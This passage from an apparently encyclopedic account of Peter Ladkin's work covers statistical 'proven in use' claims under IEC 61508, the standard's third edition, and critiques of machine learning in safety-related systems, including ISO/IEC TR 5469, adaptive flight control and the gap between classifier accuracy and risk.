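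Thirty million hours is about 3,400 years. For 99% confidence, the developer needs 46 million hours, or about 5,200 years. At 95% confidence, SIL 1 takes 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, and SIL 4 takes 300 million hours. Hours from many copies can be added together, so 1,000 devices could collect the hours for SIL 3 in about three and a half years, but a single failure in that time defeats the claim.

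Ladkin and Littlewood describe 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true. Strictly, this interpretation requires an assumption about how likely different failure rates were before anyone saw the record.

The calculation is simple, but it holds only under strict conditions:

- The software stays the same throughout, with no updates.
- Future inputs follow the same pattern as past ones.
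- Somebody notices and records every failure.
- The chance of failure stays constant and does not depend on what the software did earlier.
- Nothing unrecorded in the surroundings affects the result.

Small differences between the old use and the new one matter because software can change its behaviour abruptly. Some programs stop doing their normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches them into a maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the old use but occasionally occurs in the new one, the old record is no guide to how the program will perform. A program can also depend on its surroundings in unexpected ways. One developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals, but when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

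In *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (2013), Ladkin described a fictional company that makes temperature sensors. A hundred of them have run for a total of over half a million hours without a dangerous failure, which is enough for SIL 1. The company replaces some supporting chips and sells the sensor to a plant with much longer spells of extreme heat. There the new chips report several errors at once, the error log overflows and the sensor stops. It now fails about once every two weeks, while SIL 1 allows roughly one failure in ten years. The standard required only that the new use be "sufficiently similar" to the old one. The white paper attached 90% confidence to the 300,000 hours for SIL 1. A reader corrected this to 95% in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (2013), and Ladkin agreed.

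The approach is particularly unsuitable for operating systems, although Annex D called it "particularly appropriate" for them. An operating system's behaviour depends on earlier inputs, so the only plausible independent trial is an entire run from start-up to shutdown. The exact sequence of inputs in such a run will almost certainly never occur again. Even if a client offers 100 million hours of failure-free logs, apparently more than enough for SIL 3, the developer therefore cannot show that future use will match the past.

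The method works much better for protection software that returns to the same starting state after each use. According to *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, a chapter of Ladkin's 2017 *Manifesto*, it has succeeded with protection systems at British nuclear power plants. The number of failure-free demands required is also more manageable for such software, since 4,600 support a claim of less than one failure per 1,000 demands with 99% confidence.

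One critic, in the mailing-list thread *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, asked why engineers should start from this model at all, when they could find out which distribution their data followed and use the mathematics for that. This advice is sound when there are failures to count, but a record without failures gives little help in choosing a distribution. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that Annex D is guidance and sets no requirements, and that Part 7 acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability in this way. Ladkin was concerned with what people did in practice. Assessors had told him and his colleagues of many developers who wanted to "put in the numbers" and claim a SIL.

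Ladkin saw a more promising approach in work by Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby on systems with two channels. The main channel does the normal work and may be complicated. The other is simple enough that it might be perfect, and only has to bring the system to a safe state when the main one fails. Both can fail together only if the main one fails and the simple one is imperfect. If an assessor puts each probability at one in 1,000, the product is one in a million. The assessor must add the chance of a common cause, such as a misunderstood requirement, that makes both fail. Ladkin used one in 100,000 for this, a limit from the British nuclear industry, so the total is about 1.1 in 100,000. Common causes make up about nine-tenths of that, so further testing of either channel would hardly reduce the total.

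### Risk, integrity and the writing of standards

Ladkin collected many of these arguments in *A Critical-System Assurance Manifesto* (December 2017), which he addressed partly to the engineers on the national committees and Maintenance Teams. Its *Preface* lists three problems unsolved since the first edition of IEC 61508: how to check systems with mathematical methods, what "integrity" means, and how to use statistics.

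An example from Ladkin and Littlewood shows that IEC 61508 defines "safety integrity" and "software safety integrity" inconsistently. A faulty sensor reports a sudden rise in the temperature of a chemical reactor, and the software fails to start the cooling. The reactor was never hot, so nothing dangerous happens. The failure still counts against safety integrity, which the standard defines as the probability that a system performs its safety functions, but not against software safety integrity, which covers only failures in a dangerous mode.

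The IEC defines "risk" as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In *The Notion of Security Risk*, another chapter of the *Manifesto*, Ladkin argued that this definition does not work for deliberate attacks. Once somebody has a working means of attack, the outcome depends on motive and access, and engineers cannot calculate the probability of a motive such as a recent quarrel with a lover. Ladkin proposed replacing probability with five levels, from a weakness nobody knows about to an attack program already installed in the system, and combining these with the severity of the harm. This avoids invented probabilities, but it leaves designers without a common scale for comparing attacks with accidental failures.

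Ladkin also doubted that safety should depend on risk at all. In a December 2019 exchange with Bruce Hunter, Ladkin suggested defining safety more directly, as the analysis and avoidance of harm. Ladkin added that the Maintenance Teams seemed to have "zero interest" in sorting out "integrity".

The 2013 white paper had traced some of these difficulties to the standard's origins in the process industries, where engineers can add a valve or a pressure sensor to a pipe. That approach is less useful for an aircraft, where the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses can reinforce each other until the aircraft swings dangerously. Designers seldom know in advance when this will happen, so they have no rate of occurrence to reduce.

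Another white paper, *Standards for Standards* (2013), dealt with the people who write standards. National committees could nominate anybody they liked, and the IEC called every member an "expert". Ladkin wanted recognised specialists to review drafts, as the European Union paid reviewers to do for its research projects, and to make recommendations that the committee could negotiate over but not ignore. The paper also criticised the price of the standard. The IEC version cost thousands of euros, more than most universities could afford, while German organisations could get the German versions of all the standards they needed for €400 a year.

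### The third edition

In October 2018 the subcommittee planned to finish the third edition by about March 2022. The Committee Draft came out only in autumn 2022, as Ladkin reported in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* (2022). The final vote on the software part closed on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, which did not yet list that part as published. The 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects the new edition in early 2027.

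Ladkin and their German colleagues worked for at least a year on rules for software "proven in use", which became a separate IEC specification in 2016. The third edition of IEC 61508 includes these rules in its software part and extends them to the two highest grades of systematic capability. It also refers to the 2024 specification on formal methods from the project team that Ladkin led. That document is deliberately short. It requires developers who claim to use formal methods to document items such as a formal comparison of two levels of a design, but does not explain which methods exist. Many mature methods are commercial products, which the IEC does not allow its standards to mention.

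Part 7 has a revised Annex D, which Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* lists as having new wording, explanations and examples. Ladkin played a large part in this revision and in adding more detailed wording on human factors to Part 1, and in 2022 was "pretty happy" with both. In *Current Affairs in Standardisation* (2021), however, Ladkin had admitted that the new annex left an important question open. Some colleagues had tens of thousands of simple sensors in use, with essentially no software fault in two decades. Ten thousand such devices running for twenty years would accumulate about 1.75 billion hours, far more than SIL 4 needs. The difficulty is proving that the other conditions hold, and Ladkin still could not say exactly what argument the makers should use.

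Other proposals have not succeeded. The published summaries of changes include a clearer distinction between a required SIL and the systematic capability that developers achieve, but no failure rate for software. The new edition sets cybersecurity requirements only in the hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers readers to other documents, including IEC TR 63069, a technical report that Ladkin had called "appalling". It treats artificial intelligence similarly, and Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* lists a clarification of scope and references to outside guidance.

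Ladkin had also wanted the standard to be shorter. In 2021 they suggested 30 to 50 separate documents on particular subjects, with a much shorter IEC 61508 that referred to them. The specification on formal methods remains separate, but the rules on "proven in use" have gone back into the main text.

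## Writing on machine learning in safety-related systems, from 2018

The new edition of IEC 61508 leaves artificial intelligence to other documents. Ladkin had been writing about the subject since November 2018, first on the System Safety Mailing List at Bielefeld and on a blog.

Their main concern was machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs match a collection of examples, so nobody writes the rules by hand. In a neural network, these numbers are the weights in a long chain of simple calculations. After training, the engineers have a working program but no readable design to compare with the requirements, and many of the techniques in IEC 61508 depend on such a design.

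### Safety and "AI safety"

On 9 November 2018 Robert Schaefer, a subscriber to the list, posted a link to an "AI safety" researcher's website. The site described short-term problems such as biased models and attackers who slip bad examples into the training data. The medium-term aims were to prevent unwanted side effects and keep powerful systems under human control, and the long-term aim was to align superintelligent machines with human values.

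The next morning, Ladkin (2018) objected in *AI and safety* that nothing in this list connected the problems with harm to people or the environment, or with damage to things. Ladkin wondered whether the researchers meant reliability, and said safety engineers had been pointing out this confusion for three decades. A few hours later, Ladkin announced a longer version, "Safety and AI Safety", on the blog.

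Reliability and safety are different properties. The controller on the pressurised tank is unreliable but safe if it keeps stopping the pump for no reason, and reliable but dangerous if it follows its specification perfectly when somebody has set the pressure limit too high. But Ladkin's suspicion does not fit every item on the website's list. Preventing side effects is not a matter of reliability, because a system can do its assigned job every time and still break something else.

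Olwen Morgan (2018), replying in the same thread, thought Ladkin was focusing on details and missing the larger problem. In Morgan's view, engineers could hardly classify the ways AI goes wrong and would learn only from experience. Ladkin answered that IEC 61508 already provides another way. Under the standard, anyone who puts a neural network into the working path of a system must show that the risk is acceptable. If it is not, they must remove the network or reduce the risk by other means.

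Ladkin illustrated this with flight control, where the rules demand a probability of dangerous failure of about one in a billion. One way to show that a controller is stable is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls whenever the system is away from its target, like the height of a marble settling in a bowl. A static network keeps the same weights after training, so engineers can analyse a fixed object, and Ladkin's verdict on static networks was "maybe". A dynamic network goes on changing its weights in use, so a proof would have to cover every network it might become. Ladkin ruled out dynamic networks, and saw no prospect for those that learn without supervision.

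Morgan was willing to believe this about static networks but asked about all the other AI techniques. AI is valuable because it finds solutions that people do not, and for the same reason it may fail in ways that nobody suspects. Hazard analysis can deal only with failures that somebody has thought of. Morgan therefore wanted a database of cases in which AI had behaved in totally unexpected ways, whether or not anyone was harmed.

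Ladkin's rule partly addresses this objection. Engineers who know they cannot list a network's failures cannot show that its risk is acceptable, so they have to leave the network out. The rule does not help when engineers wrongly believe their list is complete. Morgan's database would help in that case, much as Ladkin's compendium of incidents had helped with airliners.

### Failures of machine learning

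In a December 2019 message, *Failure Modes in ML*, Ladkin (2019) sent the list a new classification of machine-learning failures, the kind of thing Morgan had found missing. It separated failures that an attacker causes from those in which the system produces an unsafe result without any attack. Ganesh Pai (2019) asked whether it was usual to mix a component's failures with flaws in its development process, since the flaws might cause the failures. Derek Jones (2019) was unimpressed, arguing that learned models are essentially programs and that everybody knows programs misbehave. Ladkin replied that Jones, who normally insisted on reasons, had not given any.

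Bruce Hunter (2019) thought it too early to treat these as ordinary software failures. Under IEC 61508, a failure is systematic if it is deterministically linked to a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or something similar. Hunter accepted that these failures are linked in this way to the learning process, the environment and the data, but questioned whether a design change could remove those causes. A network that continues to learn may also acquire new faults after approval.

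Ladkin did not believe that anyone could work out the effect of rounding in a network's trillions of calculations, and therefore doubted even the deterministic link. Strictly, this is a limit on what engineers can find out, since the same operations in the same order produce the same rounding errors. In practice, the effect is similar to that of a non-deterministic link, because engineers cannot remove a cause they cannot trace. Ladkin added that dynamic networks, which NASA saw no hope of analysing, had worked best in its flight experiments.

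Ladkin was still open to AI on the roads. In the same message they praised California's supervision of self-driving cars and offered their village as a test site. Drivers there took a long blind bend at up to twice the 30 km/h limit, and a Waymo car keeping to the limit would stop those behind it from speeding.

### How much harm to count

Other safety engineers have asked whether their discipline defines harm too narrowly. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Ibrahim Habli (2024) argued that the field was unlikely to make quick or lasting progress until people agreed on what counts as using AI safely. Habli and John McDermid, both at the University of York, also wrote *Risk of What* with eight others (Fearnley, Cairns et al., 2025). The paper describes growing pressure on system safety to look beyond physical harm to people, property and the environment. The critics it discusses consider the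 focus on physical harm necessary but not sufficient, because AI can also reinforce harms built into social systems.

In 2019 Hunter had mentioned a possible example, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which was meant to detect welfare fraud. It did a great deal of damage to vulnerable people before the government admitted that it had failed, though no machine physically injured anyone. Ladkin's preferred definition of safety, the analysis and avoidance of harm, could cover such a case if "harm" were defined broadly enough. Applying it would be difficult in practice, because engineers can agree on whether a tank has burst much more easily than on how unjust a benefits system is, or on when they have made it acceptable.

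Official usage of "AI safety" has since acquired the connection with harm that Ladkin found missing in 2018. Rough (2026) reports in *AI safety*, a briefing for the British Parliament, that the UK government uses the term to mean preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. Among researchers, *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) found no consensus on what makes a research topic part of the field.

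### The drafting of TR 5469

Meanwhile, standards committees had begun to write ISO/IEC 5469, a guidance document on functional safety and AI shared by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC. By early 2021, people working on it were suggesting that it was nearly ready. In *Observations on ML subsystems of safety-related systems*, Ladkin (2022) recalled doubting that many of them understood AI in general or machine learning in particular. Ladkin had set out their own views in a note in April 2021. The committees still had not agreed on a text in March 2022, when Ladkin offered the note to the mailing list and remarked that the subject had proved "a little more complicated than people thought".

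ISO and the IEC published the document in January 2024 as a technical report, TR 5469, which gives guidance but sets no requirements. Ladkin's detailed criticism appeared in the *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal* that August. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) pointed out that outsiders, including courts, may take even an advisory document as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be done. A mistaken picture of AI in such a document could therefore have real effects.

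### An oracle or a controller

Ladkin tested the picture in TR 5469 against adaptive control. Control means keeping a quantity at a chosen value, as cruise control does with a car's speed. Let r be the speed the driver sets, w the steepness of the road and y the speed the car reaches. In the paper's textbook example, a controller that sets the throttle from r alone gives y = r − 5w. If the driver sets 55 miles an hour and w is 1, the car slows to 50. A better controller measures the actual speed and sets the throttle to 100 times the error, r − y. This gives y = (1000r − 5w)/1001, so the car holds about 54.94 miles an hour on the same slope. This is feedback, in which the controller's output changes the speed and the new speed becomes its input.

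In adaptive control, a neural network receives the same sensor readings as a conventional controller and modifies that controller's commands. NASA tried this in the early 2000s on the NF-15B, a modified F-15 fighter. One aim was to let the pilot fly normally after battle damage had disabled some control surfaces. The system inferred what the pilot intended and achieved it with a different combination of control surfaces and engine thrust. The aircraft carried a pilot and, if it went out of control, could have come down tens of kilometres away. Researchers checked such networks by simulating flights under many randomly chosen conditions.

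TR 5469 instead states that AI often combines a model, which holds knowledge, with an algorithm, which uses the model and some inputs to produce a result such as a prediction. Ladkin compared the model to an oracle and called it an "oracular subsystem", a component that answers questions about a domain when another component queries it. In some theorem provers, for example, a general reasoning program passes questions about arithmetic to a specialised procedure and uses the answers.

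An adaptive controller does not. Ladkin listed seven differences, three in the arrangement of the parts and four in what the drafters said about the algorithm:

| | The drafters' algorithm | The adaptive controller |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with the model | Sends it queries | Receives information that the designers fixed in advance |
| Other inputs | May have some | Has none |
| Output | A prediction, for example | Commands to the actuators, which move the control surfaces |
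| Knowledge of the system's goals | Very little, like a software library | All of it |
| Type of software | Conventional | Contains the neural network |
| Role in functional safety | None of its own, though it must be correct | A wrong command can cause harm |
| Means of assurance | Often the existing methods of IEC 61508 | Those methods are not enough |

The arrangement determines what engineers have to prove. If the learned part only answers queries, they can identify the queries the rest of the system makes and show that it answers those accurately. If the learned part is the controller, it has to be accurate on every input within its operating limits. Any safety function then has to sit between the controller and the actuators, where it can intercept a bad command.

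### The published text

Ladkin called the difference in output "irreconcilable", but it is the weakest of the seven differences. The drafters gave prediction only as an example of an output. Ladkin acknowledged this but did not examine other outputs, because he considered one irreconcilable difference enough. But if an algorithm may produce things other than predictions, one that produces commands does not contradict the text. The differences in knowledge and in safety role are more serious.

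Those differences, however, rest on wording that the drafters later changed. The passages Ladkin quotes match a June 2022 draft, which the paper reprints in an appendix. The final wording is in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unaltered national edition of TR 5469. The drafters replaced "algorithm" and "model" with "model" and "parameters". The parameters hold the knowledge, and the model calculates a result from them and the inputs. This describes a neural network and its weights quite well, wherever the network sits in the system. The drafters also removed the statement that the algorithm plays no functional-safety role. They added a definition of "AI model", one of the two terms Ladkin said the report left undefined, but still did not define "algorithm".

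Other parts of the published report are directly relevant to adaptive control. It covers conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and states in a note that its main diagram leaves out feedback loops. It also describes a "safety cage", a supervisory function that sits between controller and actuators, as Ladkin had in mind, and keeps the AI's commands within safe limits.

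There is still good reason to accept Ladkin's conclusion that TR 5469 does not deal adequately with adaptive controllers. The report gives an example scheme that grades each use of AI by its effect on safety functions. The scheme allows a network to keep learning in operation only at the lowest grade, where the AI has no effect on any safety function. A controller that learns in flight can hardly qualify, since its commands affect how often the safety function has to act. The scheme therefore offers little for the dynamic networks that Ladkin thought had worked best, beyond isolating them from safety functions.

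### Precise, accurate and traceable

The paper also proposes a vocabulary for judging models. Ladkin defines a domain as a collection of types of object with explicit properties, relations and operations, and a model as a means of answering questions about a domain by computation. The main properties are these:

- A domain is precise to the extent that questions about it have definite answers in the real world, and vague to the extent that they do not. A model is as precise or vague as its domain.
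- A model is accurate to the extent that its answers agree with the real-world ones.
- A model is traceable if it can produce, on request, a chain of reasoning that shows its answers to be correct or justified.

Ladkin's example is a neural network that decides whether a magnetic resonance scan is normal. The network has to translate pixels into parts of the body and then mark anything that deviates from normal, and it may fail at either step. There is no sharp boundary between normal and abnormal, so the model is vague, but it can still be accurate if its results match expert judgement and what later happens to the patients. It can also be traceable if it shows the anatomy it has identified and the features that made an area suspicious. A doctor can check the anatomy fairly exactly, but the grounds for suspicion less exactly. The best use of such a model may simply be to direct the doctor's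 attention to the right place.

The definitions are harder to combine than the example suggests, because accuracy means agreement with the real-world answers, and in a vague domain some questions have no definite answer. Two competent radiologists may disagree about a borderline scan, and then there is no correct answer for the model to match. Ladkin's appeal to experts and outcomes works for clear cases, but for borderline ones an assessor would need a rule about whose opinion counts.

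Two colleagues told Ladkin about further problems. The security researcher Ross Anderson's group had discovered that the order of the training examples can change what a network learns. Stuart Russell, who had read Ladkin's thesis in the 1980s, pointed out work on underspecification, in which the training data and tests don't determine which of several different networks is right. Ladkin suspected that dependence on order is a form of underspecification. Either problem would weaken the evidence for the scan reader, because a hospital that retrained the network on the same scans might get different answers.

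### From accuracy to risk

Functional-safety standards set requirements as levels of risk, which accuracy does not measure. Ladkin called the step from accuracy to risk "the big question" and left it open. That step had been taken for the drones, but only by assuming that a wrong vote on the altimeters would cause an accident. The same assumption does not hold for a car's camera system, because most of its mistakes have no consequences.

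A Chinese-led project for an international standard on AI in cars is meant to include numerical targets. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, told Wang (2026, *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*) that automated driving may have at most one incident in 10,000 hours of operation. The project would divide this allowance among the AI subsystems. The limit is ten times the highest rate of dangerous failures that SIL 1 permits, although Li did not say that every incident would be dangerous.

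Suppose a camera system classifies ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, and gets 99.99% of them right. It still makes 3.6 mistakes an hour. Even if the whole allowance for incidents were assigned to this system, no more than one mistake in 36,000 could lead to an incident. Testing the classifier on stored images measures how often it makes mistakes, but not how often those mistakes lead to incidents, which depends on the rest of the car and on the traffic.

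Mistakes also come in runs, because a system that misreads an object in one image is likely to misread it in the next. Ladkin's paper describes a case from March 2018, in which an experimental Uber car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road. The sensors had detected her, but the system kept changing its classification of her in the last five seconds. The percentage of images classified correctly would be the same if those mistakes had been scattered over several days.

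TR 5469 has the same gap. It advises developers to derive acceptable failure rates for AI functions from the target for the whole system, and the amount of test data from those rates. Developers can use this to work out how much to test, but not how many wrong answers produce one dangerous failure.

### After TR 5469

Work on a successor to TR 5469 began before Ladkin's paper came out. The new project, TS 22440, entered the work programme on 6 May 2024, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*. Part 1 will set requirements, which TR 5469 does not. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists the German project as starting in February 2025 under GK 914, the committee for which Ladkin wrote the 2009 working paper.

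According to BSI, the British standards body, TS 22440 is the work of a joint working group from the international committees on AI and on functional safety. This at least addresses Ladkin's 2021 worry about how much the drafters knew. The scope again includes conventional safety functions around a system that uses AI, so it could give requirements for an adaptive controller with a safety cage. In April 2026 the comment period closed on a draft of the examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

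The car industry has moved faster. According to BSI, ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI in road vehicles, draws on TR 5469. In August 2026 TÜV Rheinland (2026), a German testing company, announced its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800, for the development centre of the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng. The certificate covers the centre's management processes, so it is open to the objection Ladkin made to IEC 61508 in 2011, that nobody had reliably shown that a given process produces good software.
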